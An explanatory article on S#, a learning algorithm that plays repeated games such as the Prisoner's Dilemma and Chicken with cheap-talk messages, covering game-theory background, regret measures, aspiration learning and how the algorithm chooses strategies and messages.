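# Learning algorithms that avoid lying and keep cooperation going in repeated two-player games

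## The claim, and the games it was tested in

S# (pronounced "S sharp") is a learning algorithm that plays two-player games over many rounds and exchanges short messages with its partner, which may be a person or another machine. The players' interests in these games only partly agree. Both do well if they cooperate, but each can be tempted to take more at the other's expense. Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU), led the work. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reported how S# fared with people and with other algorithms.

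In BYU's news article *Let's make a deal*, Crandall said that S# is "programmed to not lie" and "learns to maintain cooperation once it emerges". By this account, programmers built in honesty before any game began, while the algorithm learned to keep cooperation going by playing. The difference matters in practice because learned behavior depends on what was rewarded. If S# had learned honesty, a game that rewarded lying might teach it to lie, whereas a programmed rule remains until someone changes it.

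The published paper is less clear about which behaviours S# learns and which are programmed. Crandall and colleagues estimate how well people would have done had they adopted the "learned" strategies of S#: continuing to cooperate once both players have established cooperation, and keeping verbal commitments. Although this treats honesty as learned, they explain elsewhere that S# derives its commitments from what it intends to do next, and so "typically" carries them out. They also designed the messaging partly so that messages would match actions. As they describe it, S# can choose whether to send a message, but not whether the message is true. Its honesty therefore seems better described as programmed than as learned.

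The other half of Crandall's statement also needs qualification. The algorithm, S#, is loyal in the sense that it does not deviate from established cooperation. The paper attributes this loyalty to the rule S# uses to pick its strategies, and people wrote that rule too. How much of the behavior comes from learning depends on how the algorithm works.

### Repeated games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

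In a repeated game, the same two players face the same choice and payoffs every round, without knowing which round is the last. In the games here, both players know the whole payoff table and see what the other did in every earlier round. They choose at the same time.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects. The version that the S# paper uses to illustrate its methods has payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 (the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row, the second to the partner):

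| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, if the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and nothing for cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who both reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Snow (2017), in a news report on the research, used the prison sentences that give the game its name to explain that betraying the partner is the logical choice in a single round, but that people who play repeatedly can learn to cooperate.

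Repeating the game can remove the gain from defecting because the partner can retaliate. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3. If both players defect in the next round, the first player gets 1 instead of 3, which cancels the gain. After a second round of mutual defection, the first player is worse off than if both had kept cooperating.

The players also must not know when the game ends, because nobody can retaliate after a known last round, so both would defect in it. Cooperating in the round before would then gain them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason, in a companion study with people, *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) ran each game for 50 rounds without telling either side the number.

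### What counts as cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two actions is called "cooperate". Most games have no such label, so a study that covers several games needs a definition of cooperation that works in all of them. Crandall and colleagues take their definition from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and it starts from what each player could secure without an agreement.

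A player's maximin value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, always defecting guarantees at least 1, while always cooperating guarantees nothing because the partner may defect every time. Mixing the two at random guarantees less than 1, so the maximin value is 1 for each player.

The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. With average payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ and maximin values *v*₁ and *v*₂, it is the pattern of play that makes (*u*₁ − *v*₁)(*u*₂ − *v*₂) as large as possible, given that neither player falls below its maximin value. For the 0-1-3-5 game the candidates compare like this:

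| Pattern of play | Average payoffs | Gains over 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate every round | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Both cooperate, but one player defects every fourth round | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.5, 1.25 | 3.125 |
| The players take turns at exploiting each other | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Both defect every round | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Steady cooperation gives the highest product. In the second row, the exploiting player gains half a point a round and the partner loses three quarters of a point. The product falls from 4 to 3.125, a sharper drop than a plain sum would show, because a loss lowers the product more when it falls on the player with the lower score. One player exploiting the other in every round is ruled out because the victim would average 0 and could get 1 by defecting.

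An earlier study from the same group, *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015), had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma in the form of a maze with gates. It ranks the outcomes in the same order, with mutual cooperation, worth 16 points each, above taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 11 points.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) note in *Cooperating with Machines*, the preprint of the S# paper, that the Nash bargaining solution depends on the actual payoffs and not only on their order. If the 5 in the table is raised to 8, for instance, the order of the four payoffs stays the same, and defecting is still the better choice in a single round. But taking turns at exploiting now gives each player an average of 4, for a product of 9, so by this definition the cooperative thing to do is to take turns.

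From here on, "mutual cooperation" means playing the Nash bargaining solution. This standard is strict, since a pair gets no credit for rounds in which it settles on a decent but second-best outcome. The S# paper acknowledges that cooperation comes in degrees but uses the all-or-nothing definition for simplicity. The simplification seems to matter little in these games. In the group's third study with people, the share of rounds that players spent in mutual cooperation correlated strongly with their payoffs (0.909).

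### Chicken and the Alternator Game

The final study of S# with people used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. The companion study by Oudah and colleagues used games with the same names and lists their payoffs. Its Prisoner's Dilemma multiplies every number in the table above by 20, so mutual cooperation gives each player 60 and mutual defection gives each 20. This scaling doesn't change which outcome counts as cooperative.

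Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Each player can stand firm or yield:

| | Partner yields | Partner stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 84, 84 | 33, 100 |
| **Stand firm** | 100, 33 | 0, 0 |

A player who yields is guaranteed at least 33, the maximin value. If both yield, each gets 51 more than that, and the product of their gains is 2,601. If they take turns standing firm, each averages 66.5, and the product of their gains over 33 is about 1,122. Mutual cooperation therefore means that both players yield in every round.

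Breaking away from cooperation gains a player less in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same scale (16 points compared with 40), but Chicken also rewards believable threats. The best reply to a partner who is certain to stand firm is to yield and accept 33 points. A player can therefore get 100 points a round by convincing the other that it will never yield, whether or not that is true.

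The Alternator Game gives each player three actions, and the labels carry no meaning:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 0 each | 35 and 70 | 100 and 40 |
| **Play B** | 70 and 35 | 10 each | 45 and 30 |
| **Play C** | 40 and 100 | 30 and 45 | 40 each |

No single cell gives both players more than 40. But if they alternate between A with Z, which gives them 100 and 40, and C with X, which gives them 40 and 100, each player averages 70.

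The maximin value here is a little harder to work out because the best guarantee requires playing at random. A row player who plays A with probability 2/9 and C otherwise averages at least 31.1, whatever the partner does. Taking turns gives each player about 38.9 more than that, so the product of their gains is roughly 1,512. If one player gets the 100 every round, the product is only about 612. Mutual cooperation in this game therefore means taking turns, although in the other two games taking turns yields a lower product than steady cooperation.

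Taking turns in the Alternator Game is also harder to establish. The players have to settle who goes first, and if both try for the 100 at once (A with X), both get nothing. The player who gets 100 must then accept 40 in the next round. If that is the row player, it can instead switch from C to B and collect 70, which cuts its partner's payoff from 100 to 35. The S# studies count loyalty from two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, which in the Alternator Game is just long enough for each player to get the higher payoff once.

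The group also tried games in which a single round takes several moves. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and they score points for sets that match or differ in the right way. They can each settle for 18 points a round, or one can take all the squares for 40 while the other gets 10. If they swap those roles each round, they average 25 each. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues identify this swapping as the Nash bargaining solution.

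### Cheap talk, lies and broken commitments

Cheap talk means non-binding messages that players can send without giving up any payoff. The rules don't penalize a player who proposes cooperation and then defects, so any penalty has to come from the partner in later rounds.

With cheap talk added, each round has two steps. First, each player sends a set of messages, which may be empty, and sees the partner's messages only after sending its own. Then both players choose their actions simultaneously. In the S# studies, players chose their messages from a fixed list of speech acts, such as proposals, threats, praise and forgiveness.

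Because the players send their messages at the same time, neither can answer the other's proposal in words until the next round. But each reads the other's message before choosing an action, so it can respond with that action in the same round. Their proposals may also clash, as when each player in the Alternator Game suggests that it should have the 100 first.

A lie here means a message stating a plan that the sender does not hold when sending it, so only some of these messages can be lies. "This round, let's both cooperate" states a plan, and so does a threat such as "You will pay for that!", which BYU quotes from S#. "Sweet. We are getting rich!" does not state a plan, and neither does "I'm really sorry I had to do that", which one version of S# in the companion study could send after punishing its partner. The claim that S# does not lie concerns only its plans, so it is narrower than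 honesty in everyday speech, where a listener might well call a program's apology insincere.

A broken commitment is a proposal or promise that the sender's next actions do not match, whatever the sender intended. Lies and broken commitments often occur together, as when a player proposes cooperation while planning to defect and then defects. But either can occur without the other. A player that sincerely proposes cooperation, then reads a threat from its partner and defects to protect itself, has broken a commitment without lying. If the player had planned to defect all along but the threat scared it into cooperating, it would have lied, even though the record of the game would show that it kept its promise.

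S# can send a proposal that is true at the time but that its later actions fail to match. It may propose to "always" play a certain pair of actions, but it reviews its strategy every few rounds and may replace it. That would explain why the paper qualifies its claim with "typically".

A log of messages and actions is enough to identify a broken commitment, but identifying a lie also requires knowing the plan behind the message. Researchers can inspect S#'s plan because it is a state of the program, but a person's plan is not recorded anywhere. Crandall told BYU that about half of the people "lied at some point", which is stronger than the paper's claim that a sizable portion of participants failed to keep some of their verbal commitments. Some of those participants may have intended to keep their commitments when they made them.

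## What theory says about honest messages and lasting cooperation

### When cooperation can last

Retaliation deters a player only if later rounds matter enough to that player. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 3*d* now, the same payoff a round later counts as 3*d*², and so on. The discount factor can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be another round. If a game has a 90% chance of continuing after every round, *d* is 0.9 and the game lasts ten rounds on average.

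The simplest punishment is permanent. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects in every later round. In the 0-1-3-5 game, a player who always cooperates with this partner gets

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and at most 1 in each round after that:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. This condition is easy to meet. A game that lasts 50 rounds on average has a *d* of 0.98.

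The threshold is lower in the other two games. In Chicken, the partner can punish by standing firm forever, which leaves the offender with 33 a round, so mutual yielding can last if *d* is at least 0.24. In the Alternator Game, the player whose turn it is to accept 40 can take 70 instead. The partner can respond by switching permanently to an action that leaves the offender at most 35, so taking turns can last if *d* is at least about 0.38.

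Milder punishments require more patience. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation is at least as good only if *d* is at least 2/3. But under tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake can restore cooperation, whereas permanent punishment ends it.

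These calculations are special cases of the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. If some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above its maximin value, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those same averages, provided the players are patient enough. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof extends the threat above. Both players follow the agreed pattern, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player down to its maximin value for long enough to wipe out the gain.

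The theorem permits many outcomes, some of them unfair. In the 0-1-3-5 game, one player could exploit the other in three of every five rounds, with both cooperating in the other two. The exploiter would average 4.2 and the victim 1.2. The victim does badly, but it can expect only 1 if it refuses. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. Crandall and colleagues list the potentially infinite number of equilibria as one reason AI algorithms often fail to cooperate.

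The Nash bargaining solution picks out one of these outcomes, but it is a standard that researchers apply from outside the game, and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect a learner to reach it. A learner could settle into mutual cooperation, mutual defection or an arrangement that favors one player, and in each case it might gain nothing by changing its strategy alone.

### Why a promise may carry no information

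Players who can talk could try to agree on one of these outcomes, but only if they have some reason to believe each other. They have no such reason in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A sender does better if its partner cooperates, whatever the sender plans to do, so one who plans to defect has as much reason to say "I will cooperate" as one who plans to cooperate. A partner who believes the message still gains by defecting.

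Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use two tests to judge whether a message about what the speaker will do is credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to do what they announced once the listener believes them. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In their simplest example, two colleagues want to eat together and like three restaurants equally well. If Susan tells Roberto that she is going to the second restaurant and he believes her, she will want to go there. If she were going somewhere else, she would have no reason to send him there. Her message passes both tests, while a promise to cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma fails both.

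The game theorist Robert Aumann drew attention to a message that passes only the first test. It comes from the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters must each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and rabbits. Farrell and Rabin give these payoffs:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

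If Artemis announces that she will hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best to keep her word, since she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she would still like Calliope to hunt stag, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. Artemis would send the same message in both cases, so Aumann argued that Calliope learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talking would help anyway.

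Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona, re-matching them at random in each of ten periods. One player in each pair marked a form to show which action they intended to take. In the Stag Hunt, 95% of the messages announced the equivalent of hunting stag, and both players then chose that action about 90% of the time. Without messages, players chose it 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The results were closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. Schlag and Vida (2015) developed a theory of credible communication that makes the same distinction between talk about future plans and talk about past actions.

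Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma for comparison, in which 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate but only about one in ten of them did. Aumann's objection seems too strong as a prediction about people, who mostly kept their word when doing so was in their interest if believed. The broken promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma clearly reflect a more basic problem, which is that in a single round a sender gains by defecting even if believed.

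### How repetition can make a lie costly

Suppose two players have been defecting in the repeated 0-1-3-5 game, and one proposes that both cooperate from now on, with permanent defection as the penalty for cheating. If *d* is at least 1/2, the proposal is self-committing, for the reason worked out above. With a *d* of 0.98, and a partner who accepts the proposal, the possibilities compare like this:

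| What the player does | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|
| Makes the proposal and keeps to it | 150 |
| Makes the proposal and defects at once | 54 |
| Says nothing, and both keep defecting | 50 |

The player earns 96 points less by lying than by keeping its word, but still 4 points more than by staying silent. So even a player that intends to defect has a reason to make the proposal. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that agree to restrict their output. Each firm would like its rival to restrict output even if it does not intend to do so itself.

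They add in a footnote that such a proposal would be self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never tried to cooperate. This can't happen in the 0-1-3-5 game, because a player can always secure 1 by defecting, but it can happen in Chicken. Two players who take turns standing firm average 66.5 each. If one falsely proposes that both yield from now on, it can get 100 in the next round. But a partner who then stands firm forever will hold it to 33, so a patient player would do better to say nothing than to lie.

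A liar's partner may also stop listening. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rational play. If the receiver ignores messages, the sender may as well send noise, which gives the receiver no reason to start listening. A partner who catches a lie can therefore ignore later messages, and the liar loses whatever it could have gained from them. That loss might be large in the Alternator Game, where the players need to agree on who goes first.

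Only some of these results apply to a learner that is still finding out how its partner behaves. The maximin guarantee applies because it holds against any partner. The discount calculation applies whenever the partner punishes permanently, whether or not the learner knows this. The folk theorem shows that suitable equilibrium strategies exist, but not that a learner will find them. Whether a message is self-committing matters only if the speaker acts on its incentives, which a learner may not yet do.

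Aumann's objection concerns a sender that picks whichever message serves it best. S# instead derives its messages from its plan, so they can carry information even where those of a purely self-interested sender would not. But a partner benefits only if it has some reason to trust the messages. In the final S# study, the interface hid from participants who their partner was, so they had to judge the messages by their content and by the actions that followed.

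### Why minimising regret leads to defection

A learner also needs a way to tell whether it is playing well. One common measure is regret, the payoff it lost by not playing the best fixed action throughout, assuming its partner would have acted the same way. An algorithm that minimises regret brings its average regret per round toward zero as the game goes on. This is a sensible aim when the learner's actions don't affect what the other side does, as with the weather.

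In the Prisoner's Dilemma, regret is a misleading measure because the partner responds to the learner's actions. Regret is calculated with the partner's action held fixed, so defecting always looks better, by 2 points if the partner cooperated and by 1 if it defected. Every round in which the learner cooperates therefore adds 1 or 2 to its regret. The learner can bring its average regret down to zero only by defecting in nearly every round, even if the partner would have returned cooperation.

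In a 100-round game against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 300 points. Constant defection would have earned 500 against the partner's 100 cooperative moves, so the player's regret is 200. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. No fixed action does better against the partner's one cooperation and 99 defections, so this player's regret is zero.

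Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, traced the problem to the comparison behind these numbers. To earn 500 points, the player would have to defect in every round while its partner reacted as if it had cooperated, which is impossible. They proposed policy regret instead, which compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned once the partner's reactions are taken into account. Let *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) be the payoff in round *t* when the learner has played the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ. The two measures differ only in what they subtract the learner's actual total from:

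- Ordinary regret starts from the highest value of Σ *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*) for any single action *a*. The learner's earlier actions stay in the history.
- Policy regret starts from the highest value of Σ *u*ₜ(*a*, …, *a*). The learner plays *a* from the first round, and the partner reacts to that.

For the 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, they rank the two players in opposite orders:

| | Points | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
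|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Arora and his co-authors also noticed that an algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by making the alternatives look bad. For example, if it always defects against tit-for-tat, its partner starts defecting in every round too, and cooperating then appears to be worth nothing.

Their remedy is to repeat each action for a block of rounds and judge it by its average payoff over the block. The blocks must be longer than the partner's memory. Tit-for-tat has a memory of only one round, so blocks of ten are long enough. Over ten rounds, cooperating averages between 2.7 and 3 points, and defecting between 1 and 1.4, depending on how the previous block ended. A learner that compares these averages can discover that cooperating earns more points.

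However, this takes time. For a learner with a short list of actions, the upper bound on average policy regret shrinks as *T*^(−1/3), where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds. In a 50-round game, blocks of ten rounds leave the learner only five decisions.

Policy regret accounts for how the partner would have reacted to different choices, but minimising it doesn't ensure that two learners will cooperate. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that two players will both have low policy regret if they minimise ordinary regret using algorithms whose choices change little in response to the partner's last few actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners end up defecting almost all the time. Neither could have done better by cooperating for a few rounds, because the other would hardly have reacted.

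Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout also have low policy regret, since constant defection would have cut either player's average payoff from 3 to about 1. Low policy regret is therefore compatible with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and like the folk theorem, it doesn't determine which one occurs.

### What aspirations can achieve

A satisficing player keeps an action as long as it earns at least the player's aspiration level, and may switch when it earns less. If the player has an aspiration level of 3 points and earns 3 by cooperating, it keeps cooperating, even though defecting would have earned 5. A regret minimiser compares those two payoffs, which leads it to defect.

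Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, studied two such players in repeated games with two actions each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to a summary by Debraj Ray, one of the four economists, a player's probability of switching actions depends on how far the payoff falls short of the aspiration. Aspirations adjust to the payoffs the player receives, with occasional random disturbances called "trembles". The economists proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

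The 0-1-3-5 game helps show why. Suppose both players aspire to 2 points a round. Mutual defection pays 1, so both are dissatisfied, and each may switch to cooperation. If only one switches, it gets 0 and remains dissatisfied. When both happen to cooperate, each gets 3, which is more than it aspired to, so neither has a reason to change and their aspirations drift up toward 3.

Now suppose a tremble raises one player's aspiration above 3, and that player defects. It gets 5 and its partner gets 0, so the partner will probably soon defect too, leaving both with 1. But because aspirations move slowly, both players' aspirations are still well above 1, so they keep switching actions until they are cooperating again. If their aspirations had fallen quickly, they might have settled for 1 point each. Even then, a later tremble could unsettle them and lead them back to cooperation.

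The theorem requires both players to follow this rule, and the slow adjustment it relies on hurts a player whose partner doesn't follow it. For example, a player's aspiration might start at 3 and move 1% of the way toward its latest payoff each round. If its partner always defects and the player divides its rounds equally between the two actions, the aspiration takes about 160 rounds to fall to 1. Until then, the player keeps returning to cooperation and earns nothing in the rounds when it cooperates.

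Other models of satisficing lead to less cooperation or do not determine how the players divide the gains. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Palomino and Vega-Redondo, 1999) models a population of players, fewer than half of whom cooperate in the long run. Napel (2002) studied two satisficing players in a simplified ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Play became efficient in the limit but did not favour any particular division. In his simulations, stubborn players, who were slow to adjust their aspirations and slow to switch actions, did better.

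S++, the learning algorithm inside S#, uses what Oudah and colleagues describe as an enhanced version of the aspiration learning in the 1998 paper. S++ chooses among complete strategies, while the 1998 algorithm chooses between two actions. The theorem is a good reason to try aspirations in an algorithm like S++, but it does not prove that S# will cooperate, least of all with a partner that learns differently.

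### Unknown partners, short games and people

No learning rule can do well against every possible partner. Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against a partner with unlimited memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one partner might always cooperate, while another cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever. The learner can tell these partners apart only by defecting.

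A learner that never defects gives up 2 points a round against the unconditional cooperator, but one that defects once to find out which partner it has will lose 2 points in every later round if it has the other partner. The designer has to choose which risk to take based on which partners the algorithm is likely to meet.

The theorems also mostly concern long-run behavior. A proof that two learners will eventually cooperate does not guarantee that they will do so in the first 50 rounds, and a person is unlikely to play thousands. Crandall observed in earlier work that leading algorithms for repeated games often needed thousands of moves to learn to play effectively, even in simple games, and he aimed to reduce this to tens of moves.

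People also care about more than the payoffs in the table. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. They add that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other does. Yet most senders in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma announced cooperation and then defected. It is therefore hard to predict from theory how people will respond to a machine that keeps its word. Oudah and colleagues evaluated their algorithms by how much the algorithms earned, how often their partners cooperated, and whether people wanted to play with them again. They did not use regret or convergence to equilibrium, because these measures often fail to track payoffs.

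## How the S# algorithm chooses what to do and what to say

S# grew out of two earlier algorithms, S and S++. S is a satisficing rule for deciding when to keep a choice and when to try another. Crandall and Goodrich studied a learner of this kind in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*. It cooperates with a copy of itself without knowing the payoffs or seeing the other player's actions. S++ applies the rule to a list of experts (complete strategies or simple learners that it can follow for a while) and sets aside any that seem unable to earn enough. S# is S++ with the ability to send and respond to messages.

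*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) gives formulas for S and S++ that the S# paper only outlines. Its list of experts is somewhat different, so the 2014 version may differ in some details from the program that later played with people.

Before the first round, S# works out its experts from the payoff table. It then repeats one cycle for the rest of the game:

1. Estimate each expert's potential, meaning the highest average payoff that S# could expect from following it.
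2. Set aside the experts whose potential is below the aspiration level, the average payoff per round that S# currently believes it can achieve.
3. If the partner has proposed a plan, keep only the experts that fit the plan, unless that leaves none.
4. Choose one of the remaining experts by satisficing.
5. Follow that expert for *m* rounds and send the messages that go with it.
6. Move the aspiration level toward the payoffs received, and update the experts.

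### Finding the possible compromises

S++ first looks for outcomes that the two players might agree on. It gives each outcome the score *ωr*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*r*₂, where *r*₁ is its own payoff, *r*₂ is the partner's, and *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 favours S++, and a weight near 0 favours the partner. For each weight it tries, S++ keeps the outcome with the highest score. Crandall and colleagues report which outcomes win in the 0-1-3-5 game at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The scores work out as follows, with the winners in bold:

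| Outcome | Payoffs (S++, partner) | *ω* = 0.1 | *ω* = 0.5 | *ω* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| Only S++ cooperates | 0, 5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation wins at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual defection never wins, because mutual cooperation always scores 2 points more.

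S++ also considers alternating between two of the winning outcomes. If it exploits its partner every second round and both cooperate in the others, it averages 4 points and the partner averages 1.5. These averages are swapped if the partner does the exploiting, and if the two take turns exploiting each other, each averages 2.5. S++ leaves out longer cycles because a partner would have trouble recognising them.

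The same method finds turn-taking when that is the best compromise. In the Alternator Game, it picks the outcome that gives S++ 100 and the partner 40 for any weight above 0.5, and the reverse for any weight below 0.5. Alternating between these outcomes gives each player an average of 70, which is mutual cooperation in that game.

When a round takes several moves, as in the Block Game, S++ applies the weighted score to whole sequences of moves, so a move's score includes the value of the best way to continue after it. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2015) used a method of this kind to reduce such games to a handful of strategies. The learner then faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among a few options whose payoffs it has to discover.

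The S++ program in the studies with people keeps five compromises. One is the closest to an equal split. Two others give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least its maximin value. In the 0-1-3-5 game these are the arrangements that pay 4 and 1.5. S++ picks the last two to spread the selection as widely as possible. Each compromise then becomes two experts, and three more complete the list of thirteen:

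- **Five trigger strategies.** Each offers one of the compromises and punishes the partner for departing from it.
- **Five expectant followers.** Each plays its part in one of the compromises but never punishes.
- **A preventative strategy.** This is probably the expert that Oudah and colleagues call Bouncer, which tries to keep the two players' payoffs as equal as possible.
- **The maximin strategy.** It secures the maximin value whatever the partner does.
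- **A model-based learner.** It estimates how the partner responds to the previous round and calculates the best reply.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this list includes many well-known strategies. The follower that expects mutual cooperation cooperates in every round. The trigger strategies include a generous form of tit-for-tat and a version of Bully, which insists on the larger share. The model-based learner soon learns to defect in every round if the partner always cooperates. S# can therefore cooperate, exploit or give in, and the rest of the algorithm decides which it does.

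### How a trigger strategy punishes

A trigger strategy punishes until the partner has earned less, counting from the round in which it deviated, than it would have earned by keeping to the offer. Suppose the offer is mutual cooperation in the 0-1-3-5 game and the partner defects once. It gets 5 instead of 3. The trigger strategy then defects, which holds the partner to 1 point a round at most:

| Round | Partner's total if it keeps to the offer | Partner's total if it deviates once |
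|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 3 | 5 |
| First punishment | 6 | 6 |
| Second punishment | 9 | 7 |

After one round of punishment, the partner has as many points as if it had kept cooperating, so it has lost nothing by deviating. After the second round, it has 7 points instead of 9, and the trigger strategy goes back to cooperating.

In the 2014 version, a counter that Crandall calls guilt keeps track of this. On the scale of the table, the counter goes up by the 2 points the partner gained by deviating, plus a margin of half a point. Each punishment round takes off 2 points, the difference between the 3 the partner would have had and the 1 it gets, so the counter goes from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to zero. Without the margin, it would reach zero after one round, and a partner that deviated would break even.

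Crandall and colleagues conclude that the partner's best strategy is to accept the offer, which holds if the partner cares enough about later rounds. With the discount factor *d* from the theory of repeated games, keeping to the offer is at least as good as breaking it when 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² ≥ 5 + *d* + *d*². This requires a *d* of about 0.62 or more, compared with 0.5 for permanent punishment.

An unfair offer takes longer to enforce. Under the trigger strategy that averages 4 points a round and leaves the partner 1.5, a partner that defects when both were supposed to cooperate again gains 2 points. But the partner was due to get nothing in every second round, so holding it to 1 point a round hurts it much less. By the same count, the punishment has to last six rounds.

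Punishing also lowers S#'s own score. In the example with two punishment rounds, S# gets 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2 points instead of 9. If it had forgiven the partner at once and the partner had gone back to cooperating, it would have got 6. Punishing benefits S# only if it prevents further deviations.

### From aspirations to a shortlist

S++ compares its experts by estimating each expert's potential, meaning what it could earn. In the 2014 version, a trigger strategy's potential is what S++ would get if the partner made its best reply, so it is 3 for the trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation. A follower's potential is the payoff from its compromise if the partner's recent actions fit that compromise, and zero otherwise. The maximin strategy's potential is the maximin value, and the learner's is what it expects to earn from its best reply.

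S++ starts with its aspiration level at the highest potential of any expert, so at first it considers only the experts that could earn the most. If these earn less than expected, the aspiration level drops and S++ also considers experts with lower potential. Crandall compares this to optimism in the face of uncertainty, a machine learning principle under which a learner assumes the best about an option until experience shows otherwise. S++ therefore does not always open with a fair offer. When two copies of it play Chicken, each tends to begin by bullying the other and turns to cooperative experts after the bullying fails.

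After *m* rounds with the same expert, S++ updates the aspiration level *α*:

*α*(*t* + *m*) = *λ*^*m* *α*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*^*m*)*R*

Here *R* is its average payoff over those *m* rounds, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration level changes. Suppose *λ*^*m* is 0.9, the aspiration level is 4, and both players cooperate throughout. Then *R* is 3, and the new aspiration level is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9. It falls to 3.81 after the next *m* rounds and to 3.73 after that. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the aspiration level approaches 3 without ever reaching it.

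Crandall set *λ* to 0.99 in 2014, which makes each of these steps about ten rounds long. At that rate, an aspiration level of 4 would fall only to about 3.6 after 50 rounds of steady cooperation.

Most aspiration learners use the aspiration level only to decide whether to repeat an action. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) calls this principle "win-stay, lose-shift". S++ uses the aspiration level twice, first to shortlist experts and then to decide whether to keep the expert it has been following.

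The shortlist makes S++ easier for the other player to understand. The plain S algorithm tries many experts early in the game, including poor ones, so its changes of strategy look incoherent to the other player, who then finds it hard to reach a compromise with it. S++ behaves more predictably because it starts with fewer experts. Crandall gives this predictability as the main reason it finds compromises faster.

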